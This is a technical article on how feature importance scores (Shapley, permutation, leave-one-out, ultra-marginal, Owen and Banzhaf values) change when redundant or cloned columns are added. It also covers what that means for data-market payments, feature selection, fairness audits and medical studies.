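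Marginal contribution importance can give a positive score to a feature that is independent of the target, sometimes because the feature improves predictions when combined with another. In an example from *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earaches. The dataset records gum chewing, earaches and cancer but not smoking. Earaches are independent of cancer, but a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker than one with an earache. Adding earaches to a model that already uses gum chewing therefore improves its predictions, and any score that counts this gain will be positive.

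Janssen and colleagues simulated a similar structure. A hidden variable S drives the target, x3 is the sum of x2 and S, and x2 depends mostly on x1. Neither x1 nor x2 is related to the target, but together they received more than half of the total importance. This reflects a large gain in prediction, since x3 alone has an R² of about 0.09, and subtracting x2 from it recovers S exactly and raises the R² to 0.92. That information is useful for forecasting, but a scientist looking for causes of the target could easily waste an experiment on x2.

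Sampling error also gives uninformative variables positive importance scores. Janssen and colleagues took the same 50 genes, left ten with a known link to breast cancer unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 40. Over 200 repetitions, all 40 shuffled genes had a positive median score. Each gene's score was its largest estimated gain across 1,226 sets of up to two other genes. A useless gene's estimated gains scatter around zero, so the largest of 1,226 is almost certain to be positive, whereas averaging them would cancel many of the errors.

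The stability proof for noise columns holds only when v is known exactly. When v is estimated from a sample, each noise column adds more sets to search and more chances for a gain by chance, which raises the scores of real features too. Catav and colleagues prove that with enough rows every estimated score comes within ε of the true one, but their bound requires another 2/ε² rows for each extra column, or 200 rows for ε = 0.1.

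### Ultra-marginal importance

Janssen and colleagues avoid the search by changing the data. To score feature i, their method

1. removes from the other columns everything that depends on i, leaving a stripped dataset Sᵢ,
2. estimates how well Sᵢ predicts the target,
3. estimates how well Sᵢ and i together predict it, and
4. reports the difference, v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ).

The removal techniques come from research on fairness, where researchers use them to remove information about a protected attribute such as sex from a dataset. Ideally, Sᵢ is computed only from existing columns, is independent of i, and together with i keeps all the information that the original features had about the target.

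The simplest technique uses linear regression to subtract from each other column the part predicted by the feature being scored. In the running example, y = X1 + X2 and X3 is a clone of X1. To score X1, the method subtracts X1 from X3, which leaves a column of zeros, and leaves X2 unchanged. X2 alone gives an R² of ½ and adding X1 raises it to 1, so X1 scores ½, as it did before the cloning. X2 and X3 also score ½ each, so the individual scores are stable and symmetry holds, but the total grows from 1 to 1½.

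Janssen and colleagues prove three properties for jointly normal data when linear regression is the removal technique and the value function increases linearly with mutual information. First, removing a feature never raises another feature's score. Second, adding any redundant variable leaves existing scores unchanged, and duplicates score the same. Third, if the correlations also faithfully reflect the causal structure, a feature scores above zero exactly when either it or the response causes the other, directly or indirectly, or they share a common cause.

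For such data, however, a much simpler score has the same properties. The stripped columns are uncorrelated with i, so the R² of the full set is the R² of Sᵢ plus i's squared correlation with the target, ρ². Measured in R², the ultra-marginal score is therefore just ρ², the single-variable score. Measured in bits, it is

½ · log₂ [ 1 + ρ² / (1 − R²) ]

where R² refers to the full set. A redundant variable changes neither ρ² nor R², which explains the stability, and the ranking is again the ranking by squared correlation. Any advantage over a table of correlations has to come from data outside the theorem.

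For other distributions, the score can depend on how the removal is done. Janssen and colleagues extend the result on redundant variables to all distributions, but their proof uses the same stripped dataset before and after the addition, and more than one such dataset may exist. Suppose again that the target equals X1 and X2 is an unrelated coin flip. X1 is already independent of X2, so it can serve as the stripped dataset, and X2 then scores 0. But X1 XOR X2 is also independent of X2, and using it instead gives X2 a score of 1, because X1 XOR X2 and X2 together determine the target.

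The simulations used random forests, 1,000 rows and 100 repetitions. They compared two versions of ultra-marginal feature importance, one that uses linear regression as its removal technique and one that uses a more flexible technique based on optimal transport. In the redundancy test, y was x1 + x2, x3 was x1 plus a small error, and x4 was unrelated noise. With linear regression, x1 and x2 scored about equally, as they should. Optimal transport and marginal contribution importance both ranked x2 slightly ahead of x1. Marginal contribution importance also assigned some importance to x4, which scored close to zero under both ultra-marginal versions.

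Janssen and colleagues plot these scores as percentages of the total, so the percentages fall when a copy is added even if the scores don't. In theory, x1 and x2 each get about a third of the total, compared with half without x3.

Another simulation favours the new method more clearly. Two pairs of correlated features contribute to the target, and the first pair, x1 and x2, has an extra effect that depends on whether their signs match. Marginal contribution importance scored all four features about equally. It uses only the largest gain a feature provides, and the extra effect appears only in what x1 adds once x2 is known. That gain isn't the largest because x2 has already supplied part of x1's information. Ultra-marginal importance first removes the shared part from x2, and it gave x1 and x2 clearly higher scores.

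The removal step can also hide how much a variable improves prediction. In the earlier sensor example, the reading is the true signal plus an error, and the target is the signal. Adding a column that records the error raises R² from ½ to 1, and marginal contribution importance gives that column ½. Ultra-marginal importance gives it 0, because removing the error from the reading already recovers the signal. A score of 0 suits someone looking for causes, but it would be a poor guide to whether the error column is worth buying.

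On the gene data, linear regression gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero, and optimal transport did so for 31. Their scores varied more between repetitions than those of marginal contribution importance. The typical spread was 42% of the median for linear regression and 29% for optimal transport, against 7% for marginal contribution importance. Both techniques are fast enough to average over many runs, which partly makes up for the variation. In an hour, the exact search handled 19 features, the search limited to sets of two handled 130, and the ultra-marginal versions handled 3,000 to 4,000. On a hydrology dataset with more shared information, neither technique made the other columns independent of the scored feature, although Janssen and colleagues considered the resulting scores reasonable.

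### Payments that resist copying

A data market has a budget, so it can't let the total grow. Agarwal and colleagues start from Shapley values and reduce the payment for any feature that resembles others:

payment(i) = Shapley value(i) · exp( −λ · Σ similarity(i, j) )

The sum runs over all other features j. Similarity lies between 0 and 1 and could be, for example, the cosine of the angle between two columns.

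The penalty has to be strong enough that copying a column doesn't raise the seller's income. A seller who adds c copies has c + 1 columns, none with a higher Shapley value than the original had, and each now resembles c more columns. Her income can't rise if (c + 1) · exp(−λc) ≤ 1. This condition is strictest at c = 1, where λ must be at least ln 2, the value Agarwal and colleagues use in their theorem. At λ = ln 2, each exact copy halves the exponential factor for every column identical to it, and the payment drops further if the column's Shapley value also falls.

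"A Marketplace for Data: An Algorithmic Solution" also proves that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out all its revenue and resist copying. If sellers A and B offer identical features and A lists hers twice, the market has three identical columns and must treat them equally. Paying out the full amount then gives A ⅔ instead of ½.

The table compares several rules for these two sellers. The value of any non-empty set is 1.

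| Rule | A, before and after copying | B, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½, ⅔ | ½, ⅓ | 1, 1 |
| Similarity penalty, λ = ln 2 | ¼, ⅙ | ¼, 1/12 | ½, ¼ |
| Banzhaf value | ½, ½ | ½, ¼ | 1, ¾ |
| Robust Shapley value | ½, ⅓ | ½, ⅙ | 1, ½ |
| A's columns as one group | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

Under the first four rules, B loses income even though B has done nothing. The similarity penalty cuts B's payment by two thirds because it treats A's second column the same as a third seller's. It also pays two honest sellers of the same information only half the budget from the start. And it can miss redundancy when a seller relabels a column's values one-to-one, because the relabelled column may have little cosine similarity to the original even though a flexible model can undo the relabelling.

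Since the Banzhaf value gives every set of the other features equal weight, each other column is in the set with probability ½, independently of the rest. If a feature appears in m identical columns, one of them adds something only when the other m − 1 are all absent, which has probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. Each column then scores 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ of the original score, and together they score

m / 2ᵐ⁻¹

of it. That is 1 for two columns, so a pair keeps the original score, but only about 0.02 for ten.

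Other features are affected because at least one of the m columns is present with probability 1 − 1/2ᵐ, where the single original was present with probability ½. Another feature's score is therefore

(1/2ᵐ) · (average gain without i) + (1 − 1/2ᵐ) · (average gain with i)

In the XOR dataset, each additional copy of one flip brings the other flip's score closer to 1. When the features are identical, as in the table, the other seller's score falls from ½ to ¼ and then to ⅛.

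The Banzhaf value also fails to protect a seller whose data someone else copies. If seller A is alone in the market, her feature scores 1. If a newcomer submits a copy, the joint score is still 1, but each seller gets ½. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls such newcomers "pure infringers" and describes protection against copying, for value functions in general, as an open problem.

Han and colleagues identify which scoring rules prevent copying from increasing a feature's total importance under diminishing returns. A feature adds most to small sets, so copying it increases the combined importance of the copies if it shifts weight towards those sets. A rule prevents this exactly when, for every size p, copying doesn't increase the total weight on sets with at most p features. They use this condition to construct a "robust Shapley value". Sets with at least half of the other features,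 rounded down, keep their Shapley weights, and every smaller set gets the weight of a half-sized set, which is the lowest Shapley weight. With three features, the weight of the empty set drops from ⅓ to ⅙.

In a three-player example, splitting one player in two raises that player's Shapley value from 2 to 7/3 but lowers the robust version from 3/2 to 4/3.

This protection against copies sacrifices the most basic kind of stability, because the weights no longer sum to 1 and their sum depends on the number of columns. With y = X1 + X2, each feature scores ½. Adding a column of pure noise lowers both scores to 5/12, and as the number of noise columns grows they approach ¼. Ordinary Shapley values do not change when noise columns are added.

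Han and colleagues tested the payment rules on markets for rows of training data, using forest-cover records and two sets of images. The share paid to a seller who copied data grew with each copy under Shapley values and fell under the Banzhaf and robust Shapley values. Leave-one-out payments were erratic because each depends on a single comparison and therefore on the randomness of training.

In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) leave the scores vulnerable to copying but deter it by charging for entry. Every participant both sells data and buys a model, and each identity pays according to how much the joint model improves on one trained on its data alone. For example, if two participants have data that are useless alone and perfect together, each pays 1 and receives 1. If the first also joins under a false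 name, its two identities pay 2 and receive 1.25, so it loses 0.75 by copying. Ohrimenko and colleagues prove robustness for data that complement each other in this way. The method doesn't carry over to explaining a dataset because nobody pays for a column to enter.

### Scoring groups first

The last row of the table avoids these losses because it uses information that the other rules don't have, namely that two of the columns belong together. Guillermo Owen's value, from 1977, turns this into scores for individual columns. It averages each column's gain over only those orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) gives the formula for groups of two. For columns j and k in the same group,

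score(j) = ½ · Σ w(R) · [ v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R) + v(R ∪ {j, k}) − v(R ∪ {k}) ]

where R runs over all collections of the other groups and w(R) is the Shapley weight, counting groups instead of columns. When one adds the scores of j and k, the terms with only one of them cancel. What remains is the group's Shapley value in a game whose players are the groups.

Suppose k is a clone of j. Then v(R ∪ {j}), v(R ∪ {k}) and v(R ∪ {j, k}) are all equal, so the Owen value gives j and k each half of what j would have received alone. Every other feature keeps its score, as it does whenever clones enter as a single player. The total and the group scores are therefore stable for any value function, and only the cloned feature's individual score changes.

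In the XOR dataset with one flip copied, each copy gets ¼ and the other flip keeps its ½. When the target is f1 AND (f2 OR f3) and f1 has four columns, those columns together keep f1's 0.65 bits, while f2 and f3 keep 0.15 each. Each f1 column gets 0.16 bits, so adding a fifth would lower each one's score below those of f2 and f3. A reader therefore still has to compare the totals for groups of redundant columns rather than the scores of single columns.

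Grouping also works for some redundant variables that aren't clones, if the group contains every feature from which the variable is computed. For example, if height, weight and body mass index form one group, any collection of whole groups contains either all three or none, so adding body mass index doesn't change any group's value or the score of any feature outside the group. If body mass index is grouped with weight alone, the pair also carries information about height, which reduces the credit given to height.

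In two recent uses, a person supplies the groups before any calculation starts. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) treats the electricity load on seven past days as one group, so that past load is scored on equal terms with features such as the weather, and then divides the group's credit among the days. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such scores, groups related signals in a fraud detector.

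When features are near-copies, the choice of how to group them can determine the result. Suppose three thermometers have a correlation of 0.91 between A and B and 0.89 for the other two pairs. If an analyst groups columns that correlate above 0.9, A and B get about ¼ each and C gets ½. With a threshold of 0.88, each gets about ⅓. High correlation also isn't transitive. If X correlates 0.9 with Y and Y correlates 0.9 with Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as 0.62, so a rule that links similar columns in a chain may group features that differ substantially.

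The same example shows that C's score depends on how *other* columns are grouped. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* describes how a data owner could exploit this by splitting one group into several. It proposes scoring a group by the sum of its members' individual Shapley values, which stays the same however the others regroup. But this sum brings back the original weakness, because the seller who lists her feature twice again gets ⅔. The paper suggests detecting and removing duplicates before computing any scores.

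Sengupta and colleagues encounter a version of this problem with the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, where the choice of neighbours determines which of two duplicates keeps its credit. They check near-duplicates by varying the neighbourhoods and seeing how much the scores change. This test would also work for groups.

### Untangling the features

Another approach transforms correlated features into independent ones, scores those, and divides the scores among the original features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) does this for non-linear relationships, using optimal transport as the transformation. It extends a classical method for dividing R² in linear models. That method replaces the standardised features with uncorrelated columns that are as close to them as possible. Each new column's score is its squared correlation with the target, and each original feature receives a share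 of that score equal to its squared correlation with the new column.

In the earlier example, X1 determines the target and X2 has a correlation of 0.6 with X1. Each feature has a squared correlation of 0.9 with its own new column and 0.1 with the other. X1 therefore gets 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 and X2 gets 0.18, which are also their Shapley values.

The total is stable because the scores always sum to R², but group scores can change. If someone adds a nearly perfect copy of X2, the two columns together receive about 0.25, and X1 drops to 0.75 (Shapley values give 0.24 and 0.76). For exact clones the transformation has no inverse, and the paper's statistical guarantees assume an inverse with bounded stretching. So untangling deals with correlation in a principled way, but it offers almost no more protection against copies than the Shapley value.

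### Reporting shared information separately

A single number can't show whether a feature scores low because it is useless or because another column contains the same information. Partial information decomposition reports these cases separately. For two features, it divides their information about the target into a redundant part R that either provides, unique parts U1 and U2, and a synergistic part S that only the pair provides:

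- information from X1 alone = R + U1
- information from X2 alone = R + U2
- information from both = R + U1 + U2 + S

If X2 is a clone of X1, all three totals are equal. When none of the parts is negative, U1, U2 and S must then be zero, which leaves only the redundant part. A reader would see that both columns matter and that either can replace the other.

Most other cases are less clear, since there are four unknowns and only three equations. Let the target be a number from 0 to 3 whose two binary digits are independent coin flips. Each flip provides 1 bit about the target, and the pair provides 2. The equations allow the natural answer, in which each flip has 1 unique bit, but they also allow 1 redundant bit, 1 synergistic bit and nothing unique. Minimum mutual information, a common rule that sets R to the smaller of the two single-feature amounts, gives the second answer. *The mathematical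 landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many competing definitions of redundancy proposed to supply the missing equation.

The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two features to 18 with three and 166 with four. Adding a clone to a two-feature dataset therefore increases the number of parts to report, even if it adds no information.

The Hi-Fi method gives only three numbers per feature, for its unique, redundant and synergistic parts. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) describes the method as an adaptive form of leave-one-out importance and extends it to single rows of data. The method searches for the sets of other features to which a feature adds the least and the most predictive power. The unique part is the smallest gain. The redundant part is the feature's predictive power alone minus the smallest gain, and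 the synergistic part is the largest gain minus the feature's predictive power alone. The three parts sum to the largest gain, which is marginal contribution importance, so adding a clone can't change their sum.

In the running example, X1 starts with only a unique part of ½. After the cloning, X1 and X3 each have a redundant part of ½ and a unique part of 0, while X2 keeps its unique part of ½. These parts are more informative than any of the single scores because they show both that X1 predicts half of the variance and that the dataset now contains a substitute for it. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) compares the method with the minimum mutual information rule.

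Hi-Fi can still fail to identify a clone. Each flip in the XOR dataset has a synergistic part of 1 and no redundant part, because it predicts nothing alone. Adding a copy of one flip gives all three columns the same scores (0 unique, 0 redundant and 1 synergistic), so the scores don't distinguish the two identical columns from the third.

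## What instability means for reading a score

An importance score describes a feature together with the other columns in its dataset. In the running example, y = X1 + X2, each feature has half of the total importance under all the scores below. Suppose someone clones X1 and refits a linear model that splits the weight evenly between the two copies. X1's relation to y is the same as before, but its percentage is not:

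| Score | X1's share before | X1's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Single-variable, marginal contribution | 50% | 33% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 25% |
| Permutation importance | 50% | 17% |
| Leave-one-out importance | 50% | 0% |

The statement "this feature accounts for 30%" therefore means little without the method, the list of columns, and the quantity that the 30% is a share of. If all the features together explain 20% of the variance, a feature with 30% of the total Shapley value gets credit for 6% of the variance. Permutation and leave-one-out scores don't sum to the explained variance, so their percentages can't be converted this way.

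### Readings that fail and readings that hold

Studies that include different variables can give the same variable different importance scores, even if they examine the same people. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2026) used 20 predictors to identify slow walking, weak grip or poor balance in 1,961 middle-aged and older Mexicans. The predictors included systolic and diastolic blood pressure and two exact functions of them, pulse pressure and mean arterial pressure. Leaving out these two functions could change the scores for systolic and diastolic pressure.

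Ranks have the same problem, as the example with four copies of f1 showed. Body mass index ranked 12th of the 20 predictors, but height ranked third, weight fourth, and the product of body mass index and age fifth. The rank of 12 therefore describes one column and is a poor guide to the importance of body size.

A cut-off can remove a strong predictor when the table contains copies of it. Suppose an analyst keeps every feature with at least 10% of the total importance. A feature with 30% passes, but if the table has four identical columns for it and they split the 30% evenly, each has 7.5% and the analyst drops all four. Adding uninformative columns can lower a cut-off set at the average score. With ten features, the average share is 10%. Adding ten columns that score zero lowers it to 5%, so a feature with 6% now passes.

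A score remains correct as a statement about the named columns, method and, where there is one, model. *Treatment burden and health-related quality of life in adults with multiple conditions* (2026) describes its random forest scores as conditional on the selected predictors. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026) describes SHAP values as properties of the fitted model and not of the underlying biology. Adding a column can't make such statements false, though they are less exciting than "the main risk factor is X".

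### Keeping the highest-scoring features

Many analysts use importance scores to choose columns, for example by keeping the top ten. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that Shapley's axioms give no support for this. They use two small examples, each with three features:

| Known features | Taxicab | Secret holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
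| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley values** | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 4 |

In the taxicab example, passengers 1 and 2 live on the way to passenger 3's home, so the fare depends only on who travels farthest. Feature 3 alone is worth the full 10, yet the other two features receive a combined score of 4.

In the secret-holder example, features 2 and 3 behave like clones, because each has a value of 7 alone and adding the other doesn't increase it. Feature 1 has no value alone but raises the value from 7 to 10 when added to either of them. It has the lowest Shapley value, so an analyst who keeps the top two features gets a value of only 7. Dropping feature 2 or 3 instead would keep the full value of 10.

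The same thing happens in simulated data. Fryer and colleagues let the target be X1 + X2 + X3 plus noise, and let Z be the same sum plus separate noise, with equal variance for all five terms. Z adds no information about the target once the X's are known. With R² as the value function, each X scores 0.25 without Z. When Z is included, it scores 0.26 and each X scores 0.16. The top three features are then Z and two of the X's, which together have an R² of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the three X's.

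Fryer and colleagues also fitted XGBoost to a million simulated rows. The mean absolute SHAP value was 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each X. If the model had learned the true formula, it would not use Z, and Z's interventional SHAP value would be zero. Z's value of 1.4 must therefore come from the fitted trees or from the way the software hid features. SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to the reduction in a model's error, gave Z a score of 1 and each X a score of 4.

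SAGE also ranked the needed features first in another simulation where SHAP failed. But in data modelled on the secret holder, both methods ranked feature 1 last, although it belonged to both of the best pairs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that keeping the highest-ranked features does not control how many of them are false selections.

### Dropping the lowest-scoring features

Even removing only the features that get almost no credit can be a mistake. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model whose predictions on the data clearly depend on a feature, although that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero on every possible row.

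Their example places the data on a ring, but four rows are enough. Let the pairs (X1, X2) be (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), all equally common, and let the model predict:

| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| X1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

On the four real rows, the prediction is 1 − X1. For the row (0, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. If X1 joins first, the method draws X2 from the whole dataset, and the expected prediction moves from 0 to ¼·(−3) + ½·1 + ¼·(−3) = −1. If X1 joins second, the expected prediction moves from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, so X1 scores 0 and X2 gets all the credit. The same cancellation occurs on the row (2, 1), and the other two rows have nothing to distribute. X1 therefore has an average absolute SHAP value of zero, although it alone determines the prediction on all four rows.

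The cancellation depends on the corners of the table, which contain no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling every column independently before computing the scores, so that the rows cover all combinations of values. In the example, this raises X1's average absolute score from 0 to ½. They also prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, including the real rows.

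They also prove a version for small scores. If a model with d features makes predictions between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than

d² · ε

This guarantee is weak for tables of ordinary size. Predicting ½ for everyone never gives a squared error above 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25/d², or about 0.0006 with 20 features. The bound also averages over shuffled rows. When two features are continuous clones, shuffled rows almost never have equal values in both columns, so a small average error on shuffled rows needn't mean a small error on real ones.

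A corresponding theorem covers KernelSHAP, the usual software approximation, and includes an extra term for its sampling error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for discarding features and that they aimed to give a common practice a sound basis.

### Why two clones can each go, but not both

Each of these theorems concerns one feature while all the others stay, so a low score can justify removing a feature only if the others are kept. If X determines the target and C is its clone, v({X, C}), v({X}) and v({C}) all equal 1, so either column can be removed without loss, but removing both leaves a value of 0. Similarly, if a model spreads a weight of 1 over 100 clones, each column barely affects the prediction, but together they have the same effect as the original.

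Removing a column therefore makes the remaining scores out of date. In the secret-holder example, dropping feature 2 raises feature 3's Shapley value from 4 to 8.5. But recomputing Shapley values after each removal isn't enough, because an analyst who starts with the lowest-scoring feature still removes feature 1, for a loss of 3.

Leave-one-out importance is a better guide here. It scores feature 1 at 3 and the other two at 0. After the analyst removes one of those two and recomputes, the other scores 10. If v is known exactly, dropping one zero-scoring feature at a time never lowers v, and the procedure stops when every remaining feature is needed. The remaining set may not be the smallest possible. In the parcel dataset, removing the surcharge column first leaves weight and size, but removing weight first can leave only the surcharge column.

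A medical study contains a likely case of substitution. In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 168 patients to predict death, dialysis or a kidney transplant. The estimated filtration rate of the kidneys ranked first in three of their four best models. When they removed it and refitted the models, serum creatinine ranked first. Doctors usually calculate the filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, so the models had probably been using one in place of the other.

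Qian and colleagues present the test as evidence that their feature rankings are stable, and albumin and another blood protein did keep their ranks. But creatinine's rise shows that its earlier rank depended on the model including the filtration rate. A reader deciding which weak predictors to drop couldn't have judged creatinine from the original ranking.

### Lowering a sensitive variable's score

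The same arithmetic can hide a variable from an audit. Suppose a lender's target depends equally on a sensitive variable A and an unrelated variable B, so that y = A + B. If the lender adds columns that duplicate A and refits a linear model with even weights, A's own scores fall as follows:

| Columns carrying A | Shapley value of A | Permutation importance of A | Leave-one-out importance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
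| 1 | ½ | 2 | ½ |
| 2 | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| 4 | ⅛ | ⅛ | 0 |

The predictions and the treatment of every applicant stay the same, but an auditor who looks only at the column labelled A would see its importance shrink. Real proxies, such as neighbourhood, are imperfect copies and usually have a smaller effect. In the earlier example, the feature that determines the target had a Shapley value of 1, which fell to 0.82 when a column with a correlation of 0.6 was added.

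An auditor can guard against this by scoring A and its likely proxies jointly, if someone identifies the proxies. An auditor can also compare the model's decisions for different groups of applicants. This comparison doesn't use importance scores, and adding columns can't change it if the predictions stay the same.

Other choices made before or during fitting have similar effects. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows on census data that the encoding of age or race can change its SHAP score and rank. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) finds that models with the same accuracy can give a feature very different SHAP scores, but only if other features carry some of the same information. Both papers demonstrate that these effects are possible, and *X-Hacking* presents no evidence that anyone has manipulated scores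 in practice by choosing among such models.

### Misleading rankings in medicine

Accidental misreadings are easier to find. In *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023) used 157 features of 4,512 people to predict who would have a stroke within five years. Two measures of lung function topped the permutation importance ranking, ahead of age. These measures had a correlation of 0.94, and permutation importance in random forests can exaggerate the importance of correlated features.

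Neither lung measure stood out when the researchers refitted the forest with an artificial knockoff in place of each real feature and measured the loss in performance. Each measure can partly replace the other, which lowers both scores, so lung function may still be relevant to stroke. Wallace and colleagues mention this effect and recommend scoring related features together. Only 124 participants had a stroke, so chance may also explain part of the difference between the rankings.

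They also reviewed 50 health papers from 2022 that cited the original work on random forests. Twenty-three reported importance scores from a forest, and eight of those didn't say which kind of score they used. Only two of the 50 cited any work on the weaknesses of permutation importance. Readers of the eight papers couldn't tell how adding a column would change the scores, though the review doesn't establish how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong.

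### A checking procedure

An analyst can test how a particular score behaves by adding columns whose information content is known:

1. Refit the unchanged model about 25 times with different random seeds. Record predictive accuracy, the unscaled total, each feature's score, the scores of related groups and the ranking.
2. Add a clone of an important feature, refit 25 times and record the same quantities.
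3. Remove the clone and do the same with a function of several features, such as body mass index in a table with height and weight.
4. Remove that column and do the same with a shuffled copy of a feature.
5. Compare each change with the variation between runs in step 1.

If a score has a standard deviation of s between independent runs, the difference between two averages of 25 runs has a standard error of s·√(2/25), or 0.28s. A change of more than about 0.6s is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 features, though, about one will exceed this limit by chance, so it is worth checking a surprising change with a second set of runs.

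Refitting with different seeds shows how much the fitting procedure varies, but not how much the scores would differ in another sample of people. To estimate that, the analyst has to resample the rows as well. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues refitted their model to 1,000 resampled datasets. Age ranked first in at least 95% of them, while body mass index had a 95% interval from 8th to 20th place. If adding a column moves body mass index by two places, that shift is small compared with the one a new sample could cause.

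An average measure of agreement can hide such features. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation of 0.94 between runs with 20 different seeds, which suggests a repeatable ranking. But Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues found agreement of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, across their 50 cross-validation models, even though the interval for body mass index was wide.

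The pattern of changes indicates what kind of score it is:

| Added column | What changes | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | The original loses about half; the total and other features stay the same | The copies share credit, so their sum is the useful number |
| Clone | The total stays the same, but other features gain or lose | The cloned feature complements or overlaps with them; score the copies as one group |
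| Clone | The clone gets a full score and no other score changes | The scores don't divide a fixed amount, so percentages of the total mislead |
| Clone | Both copies fall to about zero | The score counts only unique information, so a low score may mean that a substitute exists |
| Clone | The copies' scores differ widely or swap between runs | The score describes an arbitrary choice made during fitting |
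| Function of several features | Only the features used to compute it lose credit | They belong in one group with the new column |
| Function of several features | Accuracy rises | The model couldn't compute the function itself, so a higher total is justified |
| Shuffled copy | It scores clearly above zero | The method gives credit for chance matches |
| Shuffled copy | It scores about zero, but earlier features change | The extra column affects how the model is built, as in a forest that draws candidate features at random |

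The total has to be unscaled, since scaled scores always add up to 1. A test with one clone can miss a problem, as it did with the Banzhaf value, so step 2 is worth repeating with three clones.

If the score is meant to explain a model already in use, the analyst should also run the test without refitting the model. Any change in the original features' scores then suggests that the method uses observational removal.

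### Which version each question needs

No score has to pass every test, because people who ask for importance want different things:

| Question | Version of stability it needs | A suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables predict this disease? | Stable individual scores | Single-variable score, or marginal contribution importance if combinations matter |
| Which parts of this scan show a tumour? | Stable individual scores | A local score about the patient that doesn't divide a fixed amount |
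| Which inputs does this model use? | All four versions when the model stays fixed; none after refitting | Interventional SHAP |
| How much does each type of measurement contribute? | Stable total and stable group scores | Shapley value with each type as one player |
| Which columns can we drop? | None | Leave-one-out importance, recomputed after every removal |
| How should sellers of data share a payment? | Stable total and stable group scores | Shapley value with each seller as one player |

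Neighbouring pixels in the scan, like the scientist's correlated genes, carry much of the same information, so their individual scores also need to be stable. If the pixels had to share a fixed amount of credit, each pixel of a large tumour could look less important than each pixel of a small one.

Someone who wants to drop columns, unlike the scientist, needs a feature's score to fall when a substitute is added, because the feature has become easier to do without. Leave-one-out importance behaves this way, so it is useful for dropping columns but misleading for the scientist's task. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues answer the practical question by comparing whole sets of columns. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.734, and the other 18 predictors raised it by only 0.018. Most of that gain came from body measurements, so a clinic could skip the blood tests with little loss in prediction.

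When scores determine payments, treating each seller as one player works only if the market's operator knows who owns each column, and it doesn't protect sellers from a competitor who offers a copy of their data.
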